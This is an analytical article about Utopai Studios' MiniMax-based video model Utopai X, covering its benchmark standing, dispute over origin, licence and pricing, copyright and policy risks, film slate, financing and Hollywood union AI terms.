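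Text-to-video is also an odd test for Utopai's purposes, because PAI's main advantage is that it sends the model approved pictures of the characters, costumes and places along with the text. Animating a starting picture is closer to how PAI works, but Utopai X doesn't appear in Artificial Analysis's late-October ranking for that task. Video editing is closer still to the director's request for a green coat. Artificial Analysis tests it with 217 clips, 30 of them real footage, and asks evaluators which model made the requested change and kept the rest of the clip consistent. H3 led the editing ranking in August. Post-training could have made Utopai X better or worse at editing, but Utopai has not advertised a score for it.

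A preference vote doesn't show whether either clip was good enough to use. Two models can have the same Elo score even if one in ten of the first model's clips is fit for a cinema screen and one in five of the second's, as long as viewers prefer each model equally often. A director also picks from many takes. A model whose clips are all fairly good will win most votes against an erratic one that usually fails, but the erratic model may produce the best of ten takes, which is the one that goes into the film.

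## The dispute over origin, licence and price from October 2026

Artificial Analysis listed the model as "Utopai X (based on MiniMax H3)". Several Chinese articles in the first week of October made it sound more impressive than that. On 7 October, 钛媒体 published a critique by a contributor writing as 针尖, who warned that the praise was pushing an American start-up towards a public-relations disaster. 针尖 said that nearly 90 per cent of reports had ignored the words in brackets, intentionally or not.

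The critique gives no count, and 90 per cent looks too high. 南阳新闻广播's *全球最大独立AI原生影视Utopai Studios 跻身文生权威榜单全球第二* (2026), which appeared on 2 October and reads like company copy, describes MiniMax as the basis of PAI's video generation. Mo and 机器之心 both name H3, but late. Mo calls Utopai X 自研 ("self-developed") near the top and mentions H3 much further down. 机器之心 opens with 自研定制 ("self-developed and custom-made") and mentions H3 only after listing the model's best results. Anyone who read only the headline and the first few paragraphs would have thought Utopai had built a model from scratch.

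Utopai may not have encouraged this. 南阳新闻广播 calls PAI "independently developed" but Utopai X only "custom". A month later, ifanr's *前迪士尼 AI 高管出任 CPO，Utopai Studios 技术布局再提速* (2026) kept this distinction, although Utopai X had by then also reached first place for animating a picture without sound. That article announces a new Utopai executive and also reads like company material. If both follow the company's own wording, Utopai chose its terms carefully and other outlets exaggerated them, though "custom" also lets the company avoid saying what it customised.

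The model's origin matters to Utopai's customers and distributors because it determines who controls the next version, what terms come with it, and which lawsuits they need to follow.

### Depending on MiniMax's next release

The critique is about whether Utopai resembles Qualcomm, which built its Snapdragon chips on designs from Arm, or is a trap that will leave Chinese investors with the losses. Its main concern is that MiniMax could erase Utopai's gains by releasing a better model. Suppose Utopai spent a million dollars raising H3's score from 1136 to 1150. If MiniMax's next model scored 1180 without any work by Utopai, viewers should prefer it to Utopai X about 54 per cent of the time, and Utopai would have no lasting advantage from its spending. Utopai could post-train the new model and perhaps gain another 14 points, but it would have to pay again at every release.

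This describes the disadvantages fairly but leaves out that a better base model would improve Utopai's films too, and that MiniMax would have paid for most of the improvement. Utopai would lose its lead over other companies that use the same model, but that lead was so small that it may have been partly luck.

Utopai would have a much bigger problem if MiniMax stopped publishing its model weights. Even Arm, which makes its money by licensing chip designs, went to court with its customer Qualcomm over licence terms. MiniMax, by contrast, sells its own video service, so any product built on H3 could compete with it. If MiniMax keeps its next model closed, Utopai will have to stay with H3, find another base model or negotiate for access.

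钛媒体 also doubts that Utopai can keep up with ByteDance, which pairs Seedance 2.5 with 小云雀, a tool that turns a script of up to 100,000 characters into a video with one click. Douyin, ByteDance's video app, gained 221,900 AI-made dramas and comic-style series in the first half of 2026. Only 0.47 per cent, or about 1,040, were hits, but 钛媒体 argues that this cycle of making, publishing and filtering gives ByteDance training data every day.

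Viewing figures are probably poor training data for a video model. A series can fail because its plot is dull, and its viewing figures don't show which shots have visual errors, such as a warped staircase. But ByteDance has far more data than Utopai, and it can also ask people to compare clips directly.

A day before the critique appeared, 机器之心 argued in Utopai's favour that Utopai X shows a company can win without training its own base model, and that knowledge of how productions work is harder to copy than a model's abilities. On this view, H3 is a component that Utopai can replace when a better one comes along.

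That is a good answer to the worry about dependence if the component is easy to replace. PAI already offers several video models, so connecting another should be fairly easy, but preserving what H3 learned from Utopai's training is much harder. 钛媒体 concludes that Utopai is not as good as the praise suggests but definitely not bad. It adds that every company that post-trains an open model for one industry faces the same problems.

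### Moving the training to another model

If θ stands for a model's parameters, the lasting result of Utopai's training is the difference between the two models:

τ = θ(Utopai X) − θ(H3)

Researchers call τ a *task vector*. The obvious way to reuse it is to add it to the parameters of a new base model. This can work between close relatives, but it usually fails when the new model comes from a separate training run, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Take a small network with two tables of numbers, W₁ and W₂, and a function φ that acts on each unit separately. For any reordering P of the units,

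W₂ φ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) φ(PW₁x)

Both sides give the same output for every input x, even though the tables look completely different. Suppose unit 7 in one of H3's layers responds to wet stone, and unit 212 does so in MiniMax's next model. Adding τ directly would apply Utopai's improvement for wet stone to the new model's unit 7, which might handle hair.

TransFusion, a method from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, looks for the reordering π that best matches the old model to the new one. It then uses

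θ′ = θ(new) + α π(τ)

where α sets the strength of the change. In a transformer it first matches the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and then the units inside them. It needs no training data, which makes it attractive to a company that has lost or can't reuse its clips.

But reordering a small table can't make it larger. MiniMax has listed a larger model among its priorities, so τ may not fit H3's successor. Even if the sizes match, the new model may represent wet stone with a combination of forty units, none of which corresponds to the old unit.

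LoRA-X, a method for transferring adapters between models, limits an adapter to directions of change that the original model's weights already use. It then copies the adapter only into layers of the new model that use similar directions. Its developers demonstrated it on versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which are far smaller than H3. The two methods make it plausible that Utopai could carry some of its work over to a close relative of H3, but they are weak evidence that it could do so with a different company's video model.

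The hypothetical move to Seedance in the critique would require ByteDance's cooperation, because Seedance's weights are closed. In late November, the open models unrelated to H3 were still far behind it, so Utopai has no good open alternative for now, however well the transfer methods work.

Retraining on stored clips and preferences avoids the technical problem but may breach the licence for MiniMax H3. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, a guide from a seller of hosted access to H3, reads the public licence as forbidding the use of H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model. A director's rejected takes may well count as outputs of H3 if Utopai X made them. Utopai could then use the record of those choices to train H3 further, but not to train a competitor's model, unless it has negotiated different terms. This would weaken the argument that its production data is a lasting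 advantage.

### Is Utopai X really 17 times as expensive?

钛媒体 based its price comparison on PAI's entry plan, which cost $15 a month and included 1,000 credits. Utopai X used 93 credits for each second of video, so a minute cost

60 × 93 × $15 / 1,000 = $83.70

According to the critique, H3 costs $4.80 a minute through MiniMax's API, which makes Utopai X about 17 times as expensive. The arithmetic is correct. A month's credits bought less than 11 seconds of Utopai X, which is shorter than one H3 clip of maximum length.

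The prices behind it are less certain. Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 a second for H3 at 2K in August, or $8.40 a minute, and described MiniMax's own price as only slightly lower. The critique's figure works out at $0.08 a second, so it may refer to a lower resolution or a later price. Utopai X costs about ten times as much as H3 at Atlas Cloud's price. Utopai also sells larger plans and negotiates prices with companies, so big customers probably pay less than the entry rate.

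For a 90-minute film, ten takes of every shot come to 900 minutes of generated video:

| Service and price | One minute | 900 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Utopai X, PAI entry plan | $83.70 | $75,330 |
| H3 at 2K, Atlas Cloud in August | $8.40 | $7,560 |
| H3, price given by 钛媒体 | $4.80 | $4,320 |

A studio making a feature might not care much about a $70,000 difference, since a few months of an experienced editor's time could easily cost more. Someone making a three-minute internet video, again with ten takes of each shot, would care a great deal about paying roughly $2,500 instead of $250.

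According to the critique, the extra money covers PAI's running costs, its film tools and the better model. The critique also uses the price as evidence of what the model costs to run, which is risky because a price includes whatever profit the seller can get. As a rough check, MiniMax's own figures imply that a minute of 768p video takes one hour on a single H200 processor. Utopai X's larger frames could take up to four hours, which would cost $12 if an H200 rents for $3 an hour. Running the network twice at each step would double that to $24. Most of the $83.70 therefore probably pays for something other than computing, such as the agent, storage, staff and profit.

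The H3 price includes some things that PAI's doesn't. MiniMax's hosted service produces a larger picture than Utopai X and writes the structured description for each clip, but it keeps no record of the film.

A director cares most about the price of video that ends up in the film. If p is the price per minute and a is the share of takes the director can use, a usable minute costs p/a. At ten times the price, Utopai X breaks even if its share of usable takes is ten times as high, for example one in two instead of one in twenty. That would be a very large improvement to get from post-training and better references. A smaller improvement could still be worth paying for if it saves people enough time. Utopai has not published its share of usable takes, so customers would have to run their own trial.

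### The terms on H3

MiniMax's public licence for H3 doesn't cover use in the United States. Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, on H3's download page, quotes the licence's definition of "Excluded Territories", which lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. Utopai has its headquarters in California and a production company in Seoul, and is making one of its films with a German partner.

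Atlas Cloud's guide went through the August version clause by clause. Five of the terms matter most here:

| Subject | Public licence, as Atlas Cloud reads it | Why it matters to Utopai |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | No use or modification of H3, and no display of its outputs, in the excluded territories | Its offices and main markets are there |
| Revenue | Written authorisation needed above $20 million a year | PAI's recurring revenue was $11 million in June, and the whole company may earn more than $20 million |
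| Credit | Commercial products must show the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in their interface | PAI sells access to a model made from H3 |
| Customers | The company must pass the rules on use to its own users | PAI has outside subscribers |
| Liability | The user answers for all outputs and must defend MiniMax against claims | Its films will contain those outputs |

The restriction on outputs is the most serious for a film company. Atlas Cloud gives the example of an advertisement that is lawfully generated in Singapore but can't be shown in Berlin. Utopai plans cinema releases in 2027, and a film it couldn't show in America, Britain, Korea or the EU would be close to worthless, so it can't run its business on the public licence alone.

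Calling the result Utopai X doesn't remove these terms. According to Atlas Cloud, companies own the models they derive from H3, but the licence's obligations still apply. In *MiniMax-H3-minirun*, a repackaged copy of H3, nanguoyu reads the licence the same way and treats even add-ons released under the permissive Apache licence as subject to MiniMax's terms.

Companies in the four excluded territories can apply to MiniMax for a formal licence. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* explains that the company can block abuse and copyright violations on its hosted service, but loses this control once someone downloads the weights. MiniMax therefore sells the hosted service worldwide, but wants to review how companies in the four territories will use the weights. The Q&A describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". Utopai could not have used the hosted service instead, because Atlas Cloud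 notes that customers can't fine-tune H3 there.

Developers were annoyed. One reasonably objected on the same page that weights are not "meaningfully open" if many of the people who saw the advertising can't legally use them. Another pointed out that nothing stops an individual from downloading the files anyway, so only companies will comply. In reply to a question, a MiniMax representative said applicants would get access automatically, which suggests that the review is fairly light and that an American company could get permission without much trouble.

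Later in August, MiniMax also made Comfy, known for its software for running image and video models, its only official licence reseller. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) offers licences worldwide that cover fine-tuning and client work. The Professional tier covers up to ten users and includes the distilled weights. The Enterprise tier allows unlimited users and includes undistilled weights, so a studio that pays for it doesn't have to train a distilled model, which may be difficult. Comfy publishes no prices for either tier.

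These licences appear to suit Utopai's own films better than they suit PAI. Comfy excludes companies that sell "inference-as-a-service", which means charging others to run the model, and platforms that route requests between models. PAI resembles both, because its subscribers pay to generate video and can choose between several models. Comfy also says the Enterprise tier is for teams building MiniMax's models into a product, which also describes PAI. Utopai may have needed a custom agreement.

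Comfy says that anyone running H3 locally for commercial work needs a paid licence, while Atlas Cloud reads the public licence as permitting commercial use below $20 million in the countries the licence covers. Comfy sells licences and Atlas Cloud sells hosted access, so neither is neutral. An American company needs separate permission under either reading.

It is unclear from the published accounts of Utopai X whether Utopai has that permission. The omission is not evidence of a breach, because companies seldom announce software licences, MiniMax seems willing to grant them, and the ranking openly named H3. A distributor considering one of Utopai's films should ask to see the agreement and check that it covers showing the film as well as training the model.

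### The Hollywood studios' case against MiniMax

MiniMax says it excluded the United States because of a copyright lawsuit. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company on 16 September 2025 in the federal court for central California over Hailuo, its earlier video generator. Atlas Cloud reports that on 26 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. The case then moved to discovery, in which the two sides must exchange relevant documents. In its August Q&A, MiniMax described the litigation as ongoing.

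A refusal to dismiss means the studios' claims could succeed if they prove the facts they allege. The court had not decided whether MiniMax infringed anything.

Discovery could show what MiniMax trained its models on, which would test Utopai's promises about licensed training data. Utopai made those promises before H3 existed, and outsiders can't yet tell whether they hold for Utopai X.

Even if the studios win, Utopai's films will not automatically infringe their copyrights. A claim against a film normally depends on what the film itself copies, such as a character's design. Original characters and close checking reduce that risk but don't remove it. Atlas Cloud describes a MiniMax demonstration in which H3 received a photograph of a shoe and a sportswear site as a style reference. Nobody asked for a logo, but H3 drew a famous company's logo and product name legibly. A model that adds a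 logo unprompted might also put a familiar cartoon character on a background poster in one of a film's hundreds of shots.

A court order could cause trouble sooner. Judges can order a losing defendant to stop distributing infringing material, but it is unsettled whether a model's weights count as a copy of its training data. It is even less clear what would happen to weights that another company had downloaded and changed. If an order covered Utopai X, Utopai might have to switch models halfway through a film, and the new model would have to match hundreds of approved shots.

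Distributors also tend to ask producers to guarantee that a film doesn't infringe anyone's rights. MiniMax promises customers of its hosted service a limited defence against copyright claims, but Atlas Cloud says the public licence for the weights provides none. Unless Utopai negotiated better terms, it would carry that risk alone. It may also have difficulty selling to studios, since three of Hollywood's largest buyers are suing MiniMax, which made its base model. Hans Ku, a former Disney AI executive who became Utopai's chief product officer in November, is responsible for its work with studios.

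PAI raises the separate question of whether Utopai is liable for any infringing clips its subscribers generate. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are arguing over this kind of liability in another case, against the image generator Midjourney. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney is trying to narrow the claims by relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. If the filters Shabanov described in March work, they would help Utopai answer an accusation that it promoted infringement, but they would help less against a claim about H3's training data.

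### Washington's case against Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had begun the investigation in April, and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

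The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Utopai X went through most of those steps, but Artificial Analysis published the model's origin beside its name.

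Many of the report's security concerns don't fit a film generator well. One is about models that can build cyberattacks, which H3 can't do, and another is about Chinese developers' influence over systems that handle customer records. A studio that runs H3's weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its footage to China.

The warnings about dependence apply much better. The report says Chinese developers attract users with low prices and then tighten the commercial terms, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. H3's $20 million threshold is a term of this kind. The report also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did so, Utopai might lose access to H3's successor even if MiniMax wanted to supply it.

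The report has no legal force. Its recommendations include tracking which models are in use and building American alternatives. Other Republicans and parts of Congress were already pursuing similar aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked the president to support cheap American models. A good American open video model would give Utopai a second possible base, perhaps with simpler terms.

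If the government restricted Chinese weights, finished films would probably be safe, because a film contains only pictures and sound. PAI and any film still in production would be more at risk, because Utopai would have to change models partway through.

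## The films and deals that put the system to use, October to December 2026

The most prominent title on Utopai's slate is *Cortés*, a historical epic about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Antonio Banderas joined the film in the title role on 12 October 2026. Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026) names Paul Mignot as director and Paris as the filming location. The story begins in 1519, when Hernán Cortés sails from Cuba against orders. According to the synopsis on *Cortés*, the film's page on the site of its sales agent, K5 International, he enslaves a gifted linguist called Marina, makes her his interpreter and leaves the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in ruins.

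The screenwriter, Nicholas Kazan, an Oscar nominee for *Reversal of Fortune*, has been trying to tell this story for more than 30 years. On Utopai Studios' *Cortés* page he calls it "too big, too expensive, just always 'too'". CinemaBlend's *Banderas Beats Up Aztecs* reported years ago that Antonio Banderas had signed to play Cortés in an earlier attempt, *Conquistador*, written by Kazan and to be directed by the Brazilian Andrucha Waddington.

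That history makes the casting weaker evidence that stars are becoming more open to AI. The News International's *Antonio Banderas becomes latest celebrity to team up with AI studio* (2026) says Banderas has chosen his side in Hollywood's argument over AI. It also says he had not yet spoken publicly about working with an AI studio, so he may simply have wanted the part.

The film's planned length and director have changed since August 2025. Utopai first planned two 100-minute parts, directed by its chief creative officer, Kirk Petruccelli. In November 2025, The Film Catalogue's *Utopai Studios x K5 International Promo*, a listing for the American Film Market, described two 120-minute films and named Martin Weisz as director. K5's page still names Weisz, while Utopai's names Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot*. Some of these pages are probably out of date.

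Utopai shares the film with Marco Weber's Ex Machina Studios. Фильм Про's *ИИ, индейцы и Антонио Бандерас*, a Russian summary of Variety's report, says each company is paying half. Utopai takes the United States, Canada, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Ex Machina sells the film in Europe, Latin America and Australia.

### What is acted and what is generated

Neither company has published a breakdown of which scenes in *Cortés* use actors and which come from a model. In 2025 Utopai intended to turn 3D layouts directly into finished shots, but a star on a set in Paris suggests a more conventional method. LCC_Beta版's *AI闯入好莱坞* (2026), an admiring article by a contributor to 钛媒体, says AI will recreate the Aztec city and the large battles. The actors most likely perform on a stage or a partial set, and software creates much of their surroundings.

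The standard way to combine the two is to give each pixel a number α, which is 1 where the actor covers the background, 0 where only the background shows, and something in between at the edge of a beard. The finished colour is

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the colour of the actor and B the colour of the generated background. Wherever α is 1, the model has no influence on the picture, so Banderas's face and performance stay as the camera recorded them. Nobody has to keep a generated face the same from shot to shot.

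If the camera moves a metre to the left, the generated temple in the background still has to shift by the right amount, and its shadows have to match the lamps on the stage. A generated city may also look soft behind a sharply photographed actor, because a 4K cinema frame of 4,096 by 2,160 pixels has more than four times as many pixels as Utopai X's 1080p picture.

The division of work also affects the budget. Shen told Forbes in May that a project like *Cortés* needs only 30 to 40 people, ten in creative roles and the rest in technical support. Forbes estimated that *Cortés* and the series *Space Nation* could cost less than $10 million each. Both figures predate the announcement of Banderas, and a live shoot with costumes, lighting and sound could easily exceed them.

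### Half Moon, an animated film and two series

*Half Moon* uses much less AI. It is a German-Korean drama about a neglected girl and her aunt who spend a summer on a North Sea island. Its writer and director, Hyo-joo Yang, has won a Silver Bear at the Berlin film festival. Filming began in Germany in August. In June, *Utopai Studios to Present and Invest in Hyo-joo Yang's Half Moon* (2026), a company release, described the planned film as live-action with limited support from PAI. LCC_Beta版 gives the example of AI extending a swimming pool into open water.

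A pool is safer and easier to light than the North Sea. The model has to replace the tiles and the far wall while preserving the actor, the splashes and the waterline around her body. Utopai X may suit this job, given the reported work on reflections and light in water. Success would be evidence that it can edit individual shots, but little evidence that PAI can keep a whole film consistent, because the real actors and locations already provide most of that consistency.

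*The Most Serious Fart* is an animated feature based on a children's book by Mike Bender and Chuck Dillon. Its hero, Siegfried, wants to improve the reputation of farts. Bender is writing and directing, and Joe Stillman, one of the writers of *Shrek*, is among the producers. According to ifanr, artists create the original designs and use AI to try out variations. Variety India's *Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling* adds that the film employs traditional storyboard artists and animators, so it is unclear how much of the finished movement will come from a model.

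Variety India labels its article as partner content, a form of sponsored publishing, and the text reads like Utopai's own description of its slate. The headline calls Utopai the "world's largest independent AI-native film and TV studio". ifanr later attributed that description to Variety without mentioning the partner content label. The article is still useful because a company's own account of how little AI some of its films use is fairly credible.

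*Space Nation* follows young pilots who defend Earth against aliens. Weisz is directing all eight episodes for Ex Machina, and Utopai supplies technology. *Journey to the West: The Lost 500 Years*, which Utopai is making with Huace, tells what happened to the Monkey King while he was trapped under a mountain. It is the only one of the five titles that Utopai describes as made mainly with AI.

| Title | Form | Documented use of AI | Date on Utopai's website |
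|---|---|---|---|
| *Cortés* | Live-action feature | AI tools for scale and cost, with no list of scenes | To be announced |
| *Half Moon* | Live-action feature | PAI for selected visual elements | None given |
| *The Most Serious Fart* | Animated feature | AI for variations, under artists' direction | 2027 |
| *Space Nation* | Eight-episode series | Technology from Utopai, with no list of shots | To be announced |
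| *Journey to the West* | Animated series | AI as the main method | Pilot in 2027 |

Utopai Studios says on its website that it makes its films and series with PAI, but its descriptions of the five titles don't mention Utopai X. The best test of PAI would be *Journey to the West*, because nearly everything on screen has to stay consistent without real actors or sets. On the website, Utopai promises only a pilot in 2027, though the partner article had announced both series and all three features for that year.

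### How presales pay for a film

In a presale, a distributor agrees to buy the rights to a film for its territory before the film is finished. The distributor promises a fixed sum, called the minimum guarantee. It usually pays a deposit on signing and owes the rest when the producer delivers a film that meets the contract. The producer needs money to make the film before then, so it borrows from a bank against the contracts.

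Let M be the total of the guarantees, d the share that distributors pay as deposits, k the sales agent's commission, and a the fraction of the remainder that the bank will lend. Before delivery, the producer can then spend

dM + a(1 − d − k)M

A hypothetical film has a budget of $10 million and presales of $6 million. If the deposits are 20 per cent of presales, the commission is 10 per cent and the bank lends 85 per cent of what remains, the producer has $1.2 million in deposits and $3.57 million in loans. The other $5.23 million has to come from investors, tax credits or other sources. On delivery, the distributors pay their remaining $4.8 million, which covers the agent's commission and the loan and leaves a little for interest and the producer.

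If the producer never delivers, the distributors owe nothing more and the bank has a bad loan. Banks therefore often ask for a completion guarantee, in which an insurer promises to finish the film or repay the money. The insurer would want to know what happens if a licence dispute makes the video model unavailable halfway through production.

Distributors also look closely at the cast because they use it to advertise the film. K5 had an hour-long slot at the 2025 American Film Market to promote *Cortés* and *Space Nation*, but its listing had placeholder initials instead of actors' names. Banderas makes *Cortés* much easier to sell, especially in Spain and Latin America, where Ex Machina has the rights.

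Forbes estimated that *Cortés* and *Space Nation* could fetch up to $110 million combined if their producers deliver them, although in August 2025 *Cybever Rebrands As Utopai Studios With $110 Million In Revenue* had described the same sum as already "booked". If Forbes's estimates of the sales and the costs were both right, buyers would be paying at least five and a half times what the two productions cost. That would be extraordinary, and distributors who learned how little the productions cost would have good reason to bargain.

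Much of the money from sales would not go to Utopai. Forbes names two buyers, Globo in Brazil and ZDF Studios in Germany, and credits Ex Machina with the sales. Utopai gets a percentage of the profits from *Space Nation*. For *Cortés*, the October agreement includes Brazil and Germany in Ex Machina's territories.

Some established broadcasters will buy this kind of work, and according to Forbes they paid the same rate as for productions made without AI. The sales can't show whether audiences will watch it. In October 2026 a fully AI-generated film had a wide cinema release in China and did very badly, as Landymore (2026) reported in *China's First Fully AI Theatrical Film Flayed Alive at the Box Office*. One failure is weak evidence of how a film starring Banderas will do, but after a presale the distributor carries much of the risk that it also fails.

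Delays also cost money because interest on the loan builds up until delivery. The American Film Market listing gave 2026 as the completion year for *Cortés*, and the partner article announced a wide cinema release for 2027.

### Did Utopai join the writers' and actors' unions?

LCC_Beta版 writes that Utopai became the first AI-native film company to join the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, but this can't be literally true because only individuals become members of these unions. In November, for example, 27 writers at DramaWave, which makes very short serial dramas, organised to join the WGA (Fuster, 2026, *Writers Guild Unionizes First Microdrama Studio*), but the company did not become a member.

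A company becomes a *signatory* by signing a union's agreement, and must then follow its terms when hiring for covered work. The Writers Guild of America West takes applications from employers and has a public search page for signatories. The claim about Utopai may loosely mean that it signed such agreements, but the article names no agreement, date or signing company, and neither union is known to have confirmed it.

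Forbes reported in May that Shen emphasised a willingness to work with the unions. Variety India says the production of *Space Nation* is "expected to take place in alignment with Hollywood guilds", but that is Ex Machina's production.

There is indirect evidence that somebody signed a union agreement for *Cortés*. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to act for a producer without one, wherever they film, and the WGA has a similar rule for writers. Banderas and Kazan are almost certainly members. However, the signatory could be Ex Machina or a separate company set up for the film, as is common, so a search for "Utopai" could miss it.

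Whether Utopai was first also depends on the type of company. SAG-AFTRA had already announced that Replica Studios, an AI voice company, had signed its contracts for voice replicas in video games. The union said another voice company, Ethovox, accepted its conditions of informed consent, compensation and control. Neither company makes films, so Utopai could still be the first AI film studio to sign with both unions.

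### What the union terms require

The contracts that ended the 2023 strikes set the basic rules on AI, and Perkins Coie's *Generative AI in Movies and TV* (2024) examines them. The central rule for writers, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, is that AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work. A studio therefore can't use an AI-generated draft to reduce a writer's credit. It must also tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it can't force them to use AI.

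PAI's agent can break Kazan's script into shots without obviously breaching these rules, since a shot list is not a script. If the agent wrote new dialogue for Marina and a writer then revised it, the studio could not treat the agent as the first writer.

For actors, the 2023 terms distinguish between several uses:

| What the producer makes | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| A digital replica made with the actor's participation during a job | Consent to a reasonably specific description of the use, normally with 48 hours' notice before the scan, and pay for the work the replica replaces |
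| A replica made from existing material, without hiring the actor for it | The actor's consent and a negotiated payment |
| A generated character with a recognisable feature, made by prompting with an actor's name and that feature | That actor's consent |
| A "synthetic performer" who resembles no particular actor, in a human role | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain |

If Utopai generates a shot of Cortés falling from his horse with Banderas's face, it needs Banderas's consent and may owe him for the days he would have worked. Replacing only the sky behind him requires neither. LCC_Beta版 writes that AI can already let a leading actor "see himself" speaking in a conquistador's armour. If Utopai made such a test of Banderas before hiring him, it should have had the kind of permission described in the second row of the table.

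Generated crowds are a less clear case. Effects companies have filled battlefields with digital soldiers for decades, which the contracts did not ban. Generating an Aztec nobleman with lines comes much closer to replacing an actor.

Both unions have since replaced these contracts. SAG-AFTRA members approved a new one in June 2026 with more than 91 per cent in favour, as Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The WGA agreed a four-year deal with further AI protections. New contracts usually keep earlier terms and add to them, so the 2023 rules are a reasonable guide to the minimum, but a producer filming now would have to check the new wording.

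SAG-AFTRA members also ratified new four-year contracts for television animation at the end of October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) lists expanded AI protections among the gains. These contracts cover television, so they wouldn't automatically apply to *The Most Serious Fart*.

### The objections, and the case for taking part

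Performers object most strongly to the training data. When the production company Particle6 promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", in 2025, SAG-AFTRA said the character's makers had used the work of real performers without permission or pay. Writers made a similar complaint after Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Hollywood's Labor Unions Respond to Disney's Dystopian New AI Deal* reported responses from both unions, including the WGA's statement that the deal appeared to approve the theft of its members' work.

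This complaint concerns everyone whose work went into the model, so paying and crediting Banderas properly doesn't address it. Utopai responds by promising that its training data is licensed, but outsiders can't check that for a model made from MiniMax H3.

Jobs are the other main worry. By Forbes's comparison, Shen's team of 30 to 40 would replace a crew of hundreds or even thousands. Most of the displaced workers would be set builders, costume makers, camera crews and effects artists. Neither the WGA nor SAG-AFTRA represents them, so even a full set of agreements with both unions would leave the largest group of threatened workers unprotected.

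LCC_Beta版 replies that nobody could have made *Cortés* before AI, so the film creates work and income that would not otherwise exist. Kazan's three decades of failure support this. An opinion piece in Creative Bloq makes much the same argument, welcoming AI as a way to film scripts that studios had shelved. The argument is strong for *Cortés*, although another producer might eventually have found the money for a smaller version. It is much weaker for an ordinary drama that a company would have made anyway and now wants to make with fewer people.

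The producers also promise an "ethical integration" of AI, a phrase that Diario de Cultura's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una superproducción sobre la conquista* (2026) puts in quotation marks. Фильм Про dismissed the producers' statements as the usual studio praise with a taste of silicon.

In March 2026, the makers of *As Deep as the Grave* announced that an AI-generated Val Kilmer would appear in it. Kilmer had taken a part but was too ill to film it, and he died in 2025. The director, Coerte Voorhees, said Kilmer had wanted this. That is a good answer to whether the film wronged Kilmer, but other actors may still worry about competing with AI-generated versions of dead actors.

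### CJ ENM and a new product chief

At MIPCOM, the television market held in Cannes in October, Utopai announced its next partnership, with the South Korean entertainment company CJ ENM, and the stated reason was cost. C21Media's *CJ ENM partners AI studio Utopai to reduce soaring K-drama costs* (2026) reports that Ken Oh, who runs CJ ENM's content business, believes generative AI can slash production costs and let Korean film-makers rival Pixar and Marvel. According to LCC_Beta版, the two companies said they will advance their cooperation, which is less definite than an order for a series.

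CJ ENM already has its own AI production team. In April it presented *Apartment*, a one-hour film with real actors shot against a green screen and AI-generated backgrounds and effects. Digital Today (2026) reports that the shoot took four days and the film cost 500 million won, or roughly $350,000. Jang Chang-ik, the head of the team, said ordinary methods would have cost at least five times as much.

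The backgrounds were inconsistent, and the generated images differed in resolution from the live footage. PAI's project record is meant to help with the inconsistent backgrounds, which gives CJ ENM a plausible reason to want a partner. The difference in resolution could remain, because Utopai X is limited to 1080p. Personal connections may also have helped, since Hyun Park, who runs Utopai's Asian business, used to work at Studio Dragon, a CJ ENM company.

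On 2 November Utopai appointed Hans Ku chief product officer. He had been vice president of AI and engineering in the Walt Disney Company's technology office and, according to ifanr, played a key part in Disney's partnership with OpenAI. That partnership ended in April, when OpenAI shut down its Sora video service. Earlier in his career he worked on a system that let Disney's animators draw without paper, and on a colour display that DreamWorks Animation developed with HP.

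Ku reports to Shen and oversees product, engineering, research and business development. C21Media's *Utopai hires Disney AI and engineering exec Hans Ku* (2026) describes Utopai as a developer of intellectual property and franchises, but Ku's job is largely to turn PAI into a product other studios will install and pay for. He can start that work at once, while Utopai's films can't earn much until they reach an audience.
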